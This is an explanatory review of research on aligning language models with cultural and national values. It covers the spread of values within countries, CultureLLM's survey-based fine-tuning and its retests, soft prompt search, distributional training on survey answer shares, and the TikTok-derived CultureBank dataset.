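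These percentages describe people's distance from a model, not their values. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a person who answers 2 and a person who answers 8 get the same score, even though they disagree. Mistral Large tends to answer near the middle, so its scores partly reflect how far people's answers are from the middle. That may be one reason country explains so little of the variation in them. Each score is also an average over dozens of questions, which smooths out some of the chance in single answers. For both reasons, the percentages are not directly comparable with Hofstede's 4.2%.

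How much country explained depended heavily on the choice of questions. Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 21 questions of the survey's Portrait Values Questionnaire, each of which describes a fictional person and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, country explained much less than before, both in absolute terms and relative to the social characteristics. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country explained much more than the social characteristics. The full set also includes opinions on public issues, such as climate change and European unification, and the researchers suggest that these may mainly reflect a country's politics and media. This could help explain the older dispute, since Fischer and Schwartz studied general values. It also suggests that a country label is more useful for predicting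 opinions on public issues than for predicting what people want from life.

Sweden had the highest average alignment and Bulgaria the lowest, a gap of 0.090. No single social characteristic produced a gap that large. The gap was 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.039 between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household income. The models generally matched richer, better-educated and less religious people more closely. Alignment showed no steady pattern from city to countryside, and the effect of age depended on the model.

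Wightman and colleagues also tested whether the effects of the social characteristics differed between countries. A method that could detect such differences did only moderately better than one that added the separate effects together, so the effect of education, for example, appears to be similar across Europe. In earlier research on human values, Miles and Yeh found that the effects of demographic traits vary significantly between countries, while Vilar, Liu and Gouveia found that culture hardly changes the effects of age and sex. If the European pattern holds more widely, developers could estimate the effect of education by pooling data from many countries instead of recruiting a large sample of graduates in each. That would ease the shortage of respondents that makes it hard to use labels more specific than a country.

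## Training on a country's average survey answers

When most of the variation in values lies within countries, a developer who wants one answer per question for each country has to discard most of the variation. The simplest way is to average the answers, and the best-known system built on averaging is CultureLLM. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, gave each a single answer per culture and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the result, at a cost of about $6 per model. The team made nine models, for Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish culture. They labelled the models by language partly because the available tests are sorted by language. They could find tests for Arabic, for example, but none for Morocco or Jordan.

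### From 50 questions to 500 examples

Fifty examples are too few for reliable fine-tuning, so most of the method consists of rewording the questions.

1. Li and colleagues chose 50 of the survey's questions by hand, on seven topics including work and family, migration, religion and politics. They rewrote each as a question with numbered options.
2. They attached the culture's answer. To the statement that men make better political leaders than women, the English model's answer is "disagree" and the Arabic model's is "strongly agree".
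3. GPT-4 rephrased each question using different sentence structures. A filter converted the original and the new sentence into lists of numbers with BERT, an older language model, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. It discarded any sentence that scored 0.8 or less. Five versions of each question remained.
4. Software marked the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each version, GPT-4 suggested synonyms, and the program swapped some of them in at random. After a second pass through the filter, each version had produced two final sentences.
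5. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the original and the generated questions together.

This gives 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 generated examples. They contain only 50 different answers, because the rewording never touches the answer.

The filter lets some errors through. One survey item says that a main goal in life has been to make one's parents proud, and the paper's examples of successful rewordings include "The hope to bring vanity to my parents". Such mistakes may be rare. Fifty people with degrees or courses in English rated 100 pairs of original and generated sentences at an average of 4.6 out of 5 for similarity of meaning. Results improved on most tasks up to 500 generated examples but fell on all of them at 1,000, perhaps because the model was memorising the same few answers.

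About a third of the questions are not about values. Seven ask how often things such as robbery or drug dealing happen in the respondent's neighbourhood, and nine ask about the country's elections, for example whether officials count the votes fairly. These answers describe conditions at the time of the interviews, which a new government or police force could change within a few years. CultureLLM treats them the same way as answers about religion or the duties of children.

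### Why a single answer teaches certainty

Li and colleagues write the training objective as

f* = arg min_f E[ℓ(f(x), y_d)]

Here x is a question in its original or reworded form, y_d is the answer for culture d, and f(x) is the model's output. The loss, ℓ, grows as the output gets further from the answer. Training searches for the model f* with the lowest average loss over all examples.

Language models usually train with a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the target answer. Suppose 40% of a population strongly agree with a statement, the target answer is "strongly agree", and the model gives that answer 40% of the time. The model matches the population on that option, but its loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and falls to zero only if the model answers "strongly agree" every time. Training on one answer therefore pushes a model away from matching a divided population,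 and training on ten rewordings with the same answer pushes it further. Training on the answer distribution avoids this problem, though it needs a different target for each question.

Li and colleagues consider this certainty an advantage for someone who asks about a cultural difference. They observe that GPT-3.5's answers often contained several points of view, a call for respect on all sides or a statement that it could not judge without context, while their models' answers mostly contained a clear opinion. A clear opinion may be more useful if the person wants to know the usual view in a country, but on a question that divides the country, GPT-3.5's several points of view could be more accurate.

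### One answer for two countries

For seven of the nine cultures, the answers come from a single country, such as Brazil for "Portuguese" and the United States for "English". For the other two, Li and colleagues averaged the answers from two countries: Jordan and Iraq for "Arabic", and Mexico and Argentina for "Spanish".

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Two countries with the same language answer a question on a four-point scale.

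| Answer | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strongly agree | 75% | 5% |
| 2. Agree | 15% | 10% |
| 3. Disagree | 5% | 20% |
| 4. Strongly disagree | 5% | 65% |
| Average | 1.40 | 3.45 |

The average of the two countries is 2.43, and the nearest option is "agree", which only 15% of people in country A and 10% in country B chose. A model that always answers "agree" has an earth mover's distance of 0.30 from country A and 0.52 from country B. A model that picks one of the four options at random has a distance of 0.32 from country B, so this training target is much worse than chance for that country.

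Li and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing the paired countries' answers by hand before averaging them, and they say large differences would be a reason to train separate models in future. But they give no threshold for "large", and comparing averages cannot reveal disagreement inside a country. If half the people in each of two countries strongly agreed and the other half strongly disagreed, both averages would be 2.5 and the countries would look identical.

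Pooling also makes the data harder to reuse. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) re-ran the method for Germany and Mexico. They could reuse the German data but had to rebuild the Spanish set from Mexican answers alone.

### What the 8.1% gain measured

On average, the nine models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Gemini Pro by 9.5%, and did about as well as GPT-4. A single model trained on all nine cultures beat GPT-3.5 by a little over 4%. These averages cover 68,607 items from 59 test sets.

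Nearly all of the tests involve moderating online text. In 56 of the 59, the model reads a piece of text, usually a social media post, and chooses between two labels, such as offensive and not offensive. Other tests cover hate speech, threats, abuse, bias or spam. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of the model's flagged posts that are offensive with the share of offensive posts that it flags. Li and colleagues calculated F1 for each category and averaged the results, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.

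What people find offensive depends partly on culture, so a model that has absorbed a society's values might well do better at this. The link is much weaker for spam, the subject of three of the test sets. The labels also do not always fit the culture. One of the six Korean test sets consists of English posts from Reddit. Two of the five German ones contain the same 469 posts, with a different expert labelling each set, so a German model cannot fully agree with both where the experts disagree. The posts come from a project that found people's judgements of hate speech unreliable.

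Li and colleagues connect survey answers with these tasks using a theory from social psychology that people's attitudes are consistent with their behaviour, for which they cite a 1981 chapter by Fazio and Zanna. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the same chapter for the gap between what people think and what they do.

A smaller experiment came closer to testing values. GPT-4 wrote 65 open-ended questions on the survey's seven topics. CultureLLM and GPT-3.5 answered them, and Gemini Pro picked the answer that better fit the country's culture. It picked CultureLLM's answers more often for eight of the nine cultures, all except Turkish. No one from those cultures judged the answers, and Gemini Pro may have picked definite opinions over hedged ones regardless of what the opinions were.

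Li and colleagues applied the same method to one open-weight model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its average score rose from 0.391 to 0.409, a much smaller gain than they report for GPT-3.5. Comparing models trained on different cultures' answers would best show whether the values mattered. If the Arabic survey answers improve a model's judgement of Arabic posts, a model trained on them should do better on those posts than one trained on German answers.

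### Testing every adapter on every culture

Adilazuarda and colleagues made this comparison in 2025. They added Greek to the nine cultures and used LoRA to train one adapter (a set of added weights) for each of the ten. They did this for four small models: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one only pre-trained and the other also trained to follow instructions. They then tested every adapter on every culture's posts, using the same collection of tests as Li and colleagues.

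They summarise the results in a distinctiveness score:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

Here n is the number of cultures, and Mⱼᵢ is the F1 score of culture j's adapter on culture i's test. For each test, the formula divides the score of the culture's own adapter by the best score any adapter achieved, and D is the average of these ratios. If the Arabic adapter scores 0.30 on Arabic posts and the German adapter has the best score, 0.40, the Arabic ratio is 0.75. A D of 1 means no other adapter beat a culture's own adapter on any test.

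With survey data alone, D was 0.76 for the instruction-trained Llama and about 0.78 for the other version. The results in Adilazuarda and colleagues' appendix show why. The Spanish adapter was the best on eight of the ten tests, including the Arabic, Bengali, English, German and Turkish ones. On Arabic posts, the Arabic adapter scored only 42% as high as the Spanish one. Only the Chinese and Spanish adapters came first on their own tests, hardly more than the one in ten expected by chance. On average across the tests, an adapter reached 76% of the best score on its own culture's posts and 72% on other cultures' posts.

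The distinctiveness score has a weakness of its own. Ten identical adapters would all get the same result on each test, every ratio would be 1, and D would be 1, although nothing would distinguish the adapters. Qwen's D of 0.92 could therefore mean that its adapters specialised well or that training barely changed them. D also ignores whether training helped. The Spanish adapter for the instruction-trained Llama had a perfect ratio on Spanish posts, yet its F1 there was 25.9, compared with 39.1 for the model before any fine-tuning. (Adilazuarda and colleagues multiply F1 by 100.)

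### Fewer unusable answers

Three of the four models did slightly worse on average after training on the survey data. Adilazuarda and colleagues also counted invalid answers, in which a model repeated the question, produced nonsense or otherwise failed to choose an option.

| Model | Average F1 before | Average F1 after | Invalid answers before | Invalid answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-training only | 23.8 | 27.2 | 20.1% | 14.7% |
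| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 30.0 | 28.0 | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.4 | 39.2 | 11.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1 | 48.5 | 6.8% | 0% |

The only model whose score rose had not been trained to follow instructions. Training on hundreds of questions with numbered options teaches a model to pick an option, whatever the questions are about. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the survey data improved the models' ability to follow instructions, but not necessarily their understanding of cultural values. Answering in the right form more often should have raised the other three models' scores, so those models may have become worse at choosing among the options.

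In the appendix, Adilazuarda and colleagues also report training one adapter on all ten cultures' answers together, so it saw the same questions with conflicting answers. If the value content had been responsible for good performance, mixing it should have hurt. But for the instruction-trained Llama, the mixed adapter averaged 34.6, compared with 28.0 for the separate ones, and did better on nine of the ten tests. Part of the reason may be that it had about ten times as much training data. Li and colleagues, however, had found that separate GPT-3.5 models did better than a combined one.

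The same explanation could apply to some of CultureLLM's original gain. GPT-3.5 sometimes declined to judge a post without more context, which earns no credit on a test that accepts only "offensive" or "not offensive". Fine-tuning on definite answers from any country would stop the model from doing this. The retest used much smaller models than GPT-3.5 and different prompts, so it doesn't settle whether this explains the original gain. But it does show that a higher score on these tests is poor evidence that a model has learned a culture's values.

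### Changes in factual knowledge

Adilazuarda and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as mathematics and biology, to check whether training on opinions about family and religion affected a model's knowledge of unrelated subjects. The average score of the Llama model without instruction training fell only from 35.1 to 33.6, but the Bengali adapter scored 48.7 and the Turkish one 19.7. The instruction-trained version's adapters varied less, from 40.1 to 46.1. Its average fell from 45.4 to 42.8, although the researchers describe this as an improvement.

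Adilazuarda and colleagues call these changes interference with factual knowledge, but the largest ones probably occurred because the training changed how the model chose among lettered options. By chance, this helped some adapters more than others. Fifty survey answers from Bangladesh cannot teach a model enough biology to raise its score by more than 13 points. Li and colleagues had found no such damage in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which kept its score of 56.8 on school mathematics and improved from 51.2 to 53.3 on a set of reasoning tasks.

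Translating the survey data into each culture's language made little difference to the average MMLU scores, but it changed individual scores a lot. The Portuguese adapter's score for the first Llama model fell from 46.4 to 28.8. Li and colleagues had also tried translated data and found that English data worked better on the moderation tests.

### Adding Wikipedia pages and everyday scenarios

Survey answers are brief and abstract, so Adilazuarda and colleagues tried adding fuller text from Wikipedia's article on each culture and from NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories that apply them. In one story, a woman texts a friend before visiting and asks when she should leave, and the question is whether her behaviour was socially acceptable. The table gives averages over three training runs, and its survey-only scores differ slightly from those above. Llama here is the instruction-trained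 version.

| Model | Training data | Distinctiveness | F1 on moderation tests | F1 on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama | Survey + Wikipedia | 0.78 | 31.2 | 49.0 |
| Llama | Survey + NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama | All three | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma | Survey | 0.81 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Gemma | Survey + Wikipedia | 0.80 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemma | Survey + NormAd | 0.83 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
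| Gemma | All three | 0.73 | 37.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen | Survey | 0.92 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen | Survey + Wikipedia | 0.90 | 46.0 | 68.2 |
| Qwen | Survey + NormAd | 0.94 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen | All three | 0.86 | 44.1 | 67.3 |

Adding NormAd to the survey consistently made the adapters more distinct, but the score rose by only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen. Adding Wikipedia slightly lowered the score for both models, and using all three sources never raised it. Adilazuarda and colleagues nevertheless write that the added texts consistently made the adapters more distinct.

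Llama's improvement with NormAd is the largest in the table, and fewer invalid answers cannot explain much of it, because their share fell only from 10.8% to 8.9%. The stories may have helped because judging whether a post is offensive is more like judging whether someone behaved acceptably than like rating one's agreement with a statement. That would be an advantage of scenarios over surveys, but not necessarily a cultural one. The results for each adapter in the appendix support this reading. On other cultures' posts, the average ratio to the best score rose from 0.72 to about 0.80, so around two-thirds of the rise in distinctiveness came from adapters doing well everywhere. The advantage on an adapter's own culture also grew, from about 0.04 to 0.08, but only the Spanish adapter came first on its own test.

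The Wikipedia articles may have had less effect because several described the wrong country. The adapter trained on Brazilian survey answers got the article on the culture of Portugal, the one trained on answers from Mexico and Argentina got the culture of Spain, and the one trained on American answers got the culture of England. Language labels make this mistake easy, since "Portuguese" can refer to Brazil or Portugal.

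After training on NormAd's fuller texts without the survey data, Llama scored 19.6 on MMLU and Gemma 8.1. These scores are a poor measure of lost factual knowledge, because 72% of Llama's answers and 83% of Gemma's were invalid, so the models had mostly stopped answering in the required form. Adding the survey questions, which have the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, restored that form. This may be much of what the survey data contributed to the combined training sets.

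### Searching for a prompt that matches national scores

Another method, soft prompt tuning, aims to match national averages without changing the model's weights. A soft prompt is a short series of lists of numbers that a program places before the user's text. The model processes each list as if it were a word, though it need not match any real word. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) searched for soft prompts that would give a model the same scores as a country on Hofstede's six dimensions.

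The researchers used a trial-and-error method called differential evolution. They could not use ordinary training because the scores can be calculated only after the model has answered the whole questionnaire, and no single answer is right or wrong. The program started with seven candidate prompts, each as long as ten word fragments. It had the model answer Hofstede's questions with each candidate and calculated the average gap between the model's six scores and the country's. It then combined and altered the candidates, keeping those with smaller gaps, for up to 50 rounds. A search took about 24 hours on average on a powerful GPU.

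Masoud and colleagues tested four models of up to eight billion parameters on Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. The gap shrank in 15 of the 16 model-country pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B and the United States, it fell from 21.9 points to 2.9. However, this check used the same questions as the search. On World Values Survey scores, which the search had not used, an ordinary prompt with a few handwritten cultural examples came closer than the search's result in 9 of the 16 pairs.

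Very different sets of answers can also produce the same six scores, because each score combines the average answers to several questions. In a separate series of 15 searches for China, the soft prompt with the smallest gap on Hofstede's dimensions scored only 10 points out of 100 when three OpenAI models compared its replies with those of the unadapted model. A score of 50 would mean that the two were equally good, and the other 14 prompts scored between 62 and 80. Masoud and colleagues warn that a single prompt for a country can hide important differences among its people, and recommend keeping several prompts for each place.

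## Training on the full spread of answers

CultureLLM trains on one answer per question, and soft prompt tuning aims for six national scores, so both lose the disagreement within a country. A developer can keep it by training on the distribution of answers. If 30% of a country's respondents chose an option, the model learns to give that option a probability of 30%. Surveys already contain these shares, so the method needs no new data. It needs only a different training target and a loss that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the survey shares.

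### From scores to a loss

Before a language model writes the next fragment of text, it gives every fragment in its vocabulary a score. If the options in a survey question have the labels A, B and C, a researcher can read the model's scores for those three letters and ignore the rest. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

qᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score for option i and qᵢ is its probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares these probabilities with pᵢ, the share of people who chose each option:

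KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the model matches the population exactly. It grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero for an option that some people choose.

Suppose a survey asks whether a country should reduce its use of nuclear power, keep it at the current level or increase it. Half the population say "reduce", 30% say "keep" and 20% say "increase". A model gives the three options scores of 2, 1 and 0.

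| Option | Model's score | Model's probability | Share of people | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce | 2 | 0.665 | 0.50 | −0.143 |
| Keep | 1 | 0.245 | 0.30 | 0.061 |
| Increase | 0 | 0.090 | 0.20 | 0.160 |

The loss is 0.078. Training changes each score according to the difference between the model's probability and the human share, so it lowers the score for "reduce", whose probability is 0.165 too high, and raises the other two. A more certain model that gave "reduce" 90% and the other options 5% each would have a higher loss, 0.52. If the target were the single answer "reduce", the same change would lower the loss.

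A researcher could also ask the model to write out the percentages. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two approaches on World Values Survey questions, using three open-weight models without fine-tuning them. The written percentages were closer to the real answers, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first-token probabilities scored 0.77 to 0.80 and were too concentrated on one or two options. But on 37% of the questions, the option with the highest written percentage was not the one the model would choose when answering. Training the first-token probabilities changes the numbers that determine the model's choice.

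Those probabilities don't always match the answer the model writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer in more than 60% of cases. Often the model refused to answer or began with a word such as "Sure". The mismatch was much smaller for larger models.

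### New countries and new questions

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the KL loss to Wave 7 of the World Values Survey. The paper reports using 65 countries, but its lists contain only 63, because Nigeria and Morocco each appear in two groups. The prompt asked how someone from a named country would answer a question, and ended partway through the reply so that an option's letter would come next. The researchers used LoRA to train seven models of 7 to 32 billion parameters: two versions of Vicuna, two of Llama 3 and three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further.

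The training data covered 46 countries and 150 questions on subjects such as family, trust, migration and the economy. Cao and colleagues held back eight African countries, eleven countries with medium GDP and 61 questions about politics. (They used another 35 questions, on religion and ethics, for validation during training.) They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that compares both distributions with the midpoint between them. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct after training:

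| | Questions used in training | New questions about politics |
|---|---|---|
| 46 training countries | (training data) | 0.777 |
| 8 African countries | 0.881 | 0.783 |
| 11 medium-GDP countries | 0.890 | 0.784 |

Before training, all these scores were between 0.58 and 0.66. The model handled new countries much better than new questions, which is unsurprising because it can use other countries' answers to a familiar question. The Vicuna models and the other Llama model showed the same pattern. The Qwen models' similarity scores were about the same or higher on the new questions in the unseen countries, but by earth mover's distance they did worse there too.

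The gains also carried over to a different survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. Llama3-8B-Instruct's similarity rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for the medium-GDP ones. Training and testing in Chinese gave an average of 0.816, close to the 0.823 for English.

### Naming the wrong country

A model could improve in this way without learning anything about particular countries. People almost everywhere say that family is important, for instance, so a model that learned the typical answers to each question would do fairly well for any country. Cao and colleagues tested this by replacing the country in each prompt with another chosen at random, but still comparing the output with the original country's answers.

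For Llama3-8B-Instruct, average similarity rose from 0.613 before training to 0.823 after it. With the wrong country in the prompt, the trained model still scored 0.786. The share of the gain that survived the swap is therefore

(0.786 − 0.613) / (0.823 − 0.613) = 0.173 / 0.210,

or about 82%. The same calculation for all seven models gives a wide range.

| Model | Before training | After training | After training, wrong country | Share of gain that survives |
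|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Base | 0.765 | 0.812 | 0.787 | 47% |
| Vicuna1.5-13B | 0.754 | 0.819 | 0.787 | 51% |
| Vicuna1.5-7B | 0.749 | 0.808 | 0.789 | 68% |
| Distil-Qwen-14B | 0.721 | 0.826 | 0.795 | 70% |
| Distil-Qwen-32B | 0.701 | 0.822 | 0.796 | 79% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.786 | 82% |
| Distil-Qwen-7B | 0.648 | 0.801 | 0.786 | 90% |

Most of the range comes from differences in the models' starting scores. All seven finished between 0.80 and 0.83, and naming the right country added only 0.015 to 0.037 for each. The models that started lowest had the most to learn about surveys in general, so the country's name accounts for a smaller share of their gain.

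Cao and colleagues conclude from the control that the trained models had become more sensitive to the country, and they report an average drop of 16.7%. The scores they list give an average drop of 0.026, or about 3%. The trained models did depend more on the country than the untrained ones, whose scores fell by only 0.005 on average. However, changing the order of the answer options lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's average score by 0.041, slightly more than naming the wrong country did.

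The swap probably understates how much the models have learned about countries. A random substitute may resemble the true country, as Tunisia might resemble Libya, and on many questions most countries give similar answers. In either case, even a perfect model's performance would drop only slightly. Judging the drop properly requires an estimate of how far a perfect model's performance would fall, which depends on how similar the real answers of randomly paired countries are.

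A simple average of the training countries' answers would be another useful comparison. Cao and colleagues report one, but its similarity on familiar questions is only about 0.51. Llama3-8B-Instruct reached 0.83 on the same questions with the wrong country in the prompt. These results are hard to reconcile, so I would not rely much on the reported average.

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, deliberately chose some of their substitute country profiles. They steered models towards a country without fine-tuning, using four persona prompts based on World Values Survey data, and tested them on dilemmas about whom a car should spare in a crash. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the distance from human preferences in 20 countries was 0.395 with the right country's profile, 0.412 with a random one and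 0.416 with the most different one available. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the three figures were nearly identical (0.356, 0.357 and 0.359). The right profile did better than the wrong one in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries. Resemblance between countries cannot be the main explanation for these small differences, although the method and task are very different from Cao and colleagues'.

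### Correcting overconfidence

Some of the gain that has nothing to do with countries may come from spreading the model's probabilities more evenly across the answers. The simplest way to do that is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by the same number before the softmax. In the nuclear power example, dividing the scores by 2 gives probabilities of about 51%, 31% and 19%, almost exactly the human shares, without adding any information about nuclear power or the country. Temperature scaling cannot change the order of the options, however, so if a model ranks them wrongly, scaling can bring its probabilities closer to the human shares but cannot make them match.

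Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, compared this adjustment with fine-tuning, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model and about 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys. The model's average earth mover's distance from the human answers was initially 0.22. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen, and a single temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, more than half of that improvement. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires knowing the human answers in advance.

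Jo trained with cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that depends on the human answers, so the two losses have the same gradient when the targets are the same. Cao and colleagues found that cross-entropy worked less well, with an average similarity of 0.778, compared with 0.823 for KL divergence. The formula cannot explain that difference, so the two runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their targets or training settings.

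Instruction training seems to be one source of the overconfidence. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared instruction-trained Gemma and Qwen models with their pre-trained versions, and in all ten comparisons the instruction-trained model's probabilities were a worse guide to how often each answer occurred. Cao and colleagues' two Llama models fit this pattern. The instruction-trained one started far behind the base version (0.613 against 0.765) but finished slightly ahead.

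### Twenty-two groups in the United States

The same loss works for any group whose answers a survey has recorded. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SubPOP from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It has 3,229 training questions, more than twenty times as many as Cao and colleagues used, and gives the answer distributions of 22 subgroups of Americans. Each subgroup is defined by one trait: region, education, sex, race, income, party, ideology or religion. The prompt gives the trait, for example that the respondent lives in the South, and then the question.

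Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four models and tested them on 500 contentious questions from other Pew surveys. They report that training cut the distance to human answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative, though the averages they list give 32% to 40%. For comparison, giving every option the same probability would produce a distance of 0.178. Resampling the same survey respondents produces a distance of 0.031 from the original results, which is the best any model can be expected to do.

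| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Before training, Llama-2-7B predicted the spread of survey answers barely better than giving every answer equal probability. Training closed nearly half of the gap between its starting point and the human lower bound, which is how far a fresh sample of the same people would be from the survey. Even the best model remained about three times that far away.

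More data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set produced 72% to 78% of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data as they had to reach a distance of 0.07. This is discouraging for work on countries, because the World Values Survey has fewer than 300 questions.

The trained models did well on a survey from a different institution, the General Social Survey, where Llama-2-7B's distance fell from 0.206 to 0.121. They also improved on groups that were missing from the training data. No training example mentioned age, yet the model closed about 45% of the gap for the four age groups. It closed less of the gap for Orthodox Christians (30%) and for people whose race the survey recorded as "other" (28%).

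Among the 22 training groups, Hindus and Muslims had the largest remaining distances, about 0.16 each for Llama-2-7B. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how groups answer, likewise found that models are least accurate for religious and ideological groups. In SubPOP, part of the distance comes from small survey samples. Hindus and Muslims each made up less than 1% of the respondents in one of the Pew surveys, and resampling so few people is enough to produce distances of 0.08 to 0.09.

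Suh and colleagues also checked whether the models used the group's name. They compared each group's real answers with the model's predictions for other groups. After training, the answers and predictions generally differed more when the two groups' levels of education were further apart, as the answers of real groups do. The untrained model showed no such pattern. This is better evidence than a higher average score that the label matters, though it does not show how much of the gain came from the label.

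A language model may not be necessary to predict answers to questions that a survey has already asked. In *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation*, Suh, Moon and Chang (2025) built a small network that links people to their demographic groups and to the answers they chose, without using any text. On American opinion questions, it predicted 50.7% of new people's answers correctly, against 50.5% for the best fine-tuned language model. On new questions, it needed a language model's representation of the wording and scored 50.1% against 51.8%. If language models have an advantage, it is therefore in predicting answers to new questions, which is where Cao and colleagues' models were weakest.

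### Single answers against shares

In SubPOP, Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the same questions and groups with three different targets: only the most common answer, up to 100 copies of each question with answers matching the share of people who gave each one, and the shares themselves. The table gives the distance from human answers on each test.

| Training target | Other Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
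|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 100 copies, answers in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Shares of all answers | 0.106 | 0.121 |

On the Pew questions, training on the most common answer produced only 15% of the improvement that came from training on the share of people who gave each answer. This comparison is more informative than comparing CultureLLM with Cao and colleagues' models, because those differ in their data, tests and base models. CultureLLM trains on the average answer, which the Pew comparison did not test, but the average is also a single answer and would push the model towards the same certainty in one answer.

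Copying the answers in proportion works almost as well as using the shares because the two are nearly the same task. If half the copies of the nuclear power question have the answer "reduce", the model's average loss is lowest when it gives "reduce" a probability of 50%. Using the shares directly avoids rounding and needs a hundredth of the examples. Individual survey responses could in principle work too, but the result also depends on how researchers train the model and read its answers. Ziaei (2026) found in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* that fine-tuning on individual responses made predictions more accurate but narrowed their spread.

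The choice of loss seems to matter less than the choice of target, at least in SubPOP. The KL divergence ignores the order of the options, so Suh and colleagues also tried training on earth mover's distance, which accounts for it. Both losses led to similar distances on held-out questions. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the KL divergence worked better.

### From a population to one user

Even a model that predicts a population's answers perfectly has no rule for what to say to one user. Suppose the woman in Cairo asks whether to take the job abroad, and the model correctly estimates that 50% of Egyptians would advise her to go, 30% would advise her to stay and 20% would say that it depends on her family. The model could pick an answer at random in those proportions, but then she might get the opposite advice if she asked again. It could always give the most common answer, but that would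 bring back the single national view that the training was meant to avoid. Or it could tell her how opinion divides, which is accurate but may not help her decide. The percentages don't show which of these options is best or which Egyptians she agrees with.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their models can only predict answer distributions and that they have not shown any benefit for general use. Their training targets only the probabilities of a few letters at the start of a reply. It is unclear whether this would change the advice in a longer answer, and the training could have unwanted effects elsewhere. When Jo trained the small Llama model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it remained coherent on other tasks but lost some of its ability to write creatively.

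Liu and colleagues tried to bring a model's written percentages and its actual answers closer together by mixing the two distributions, which leaves the model's answers themselves unchanged. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the mixture's top option matched the model's own answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the written percentages alone. The average distance from human opinion rose from 28.8% to 33.8%.

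## Training on norms, dialogues and online posts

Training on survey answers changes how a model chooses among a few options, but most users want a reply in sentences. Some developers therefore train on text about how people behave: descriptions of customs, conversations, or answers that native speakers have rated. Such text can cover everyday matters that values questionnaires leave out, such as tipping or visiting a friend. Its reliability depends on who wrote it and which people it describes.

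### Customs from TikTok and Reddit

For *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) turned 34,000 TikTok posts tagged "#cultureshock" or "#culturaldifference" and 720,000 English comments into 11,754 short descriptions of customs.

1. A small classifier picked out about 400,000 comments that seemed to concern culture.
2. Llama 2 filled in a form for each comment, giving the cultural group, the setting, who does what, and whether the commenter agrees that this is the custom.
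3. A program grouped similar forms and dropped groups with fewer than five. Another model summarised each remaining group in one description.
4. Filters and manual checks removed toxic content, some controversial material and personal details.

The label is the group the comment mentions, such as "Californian" or "international student", so it can be more specific than a country. The TikTok data has 730 groups. But the label describes the people in the comment, and the form has no field for the commenter's own background.

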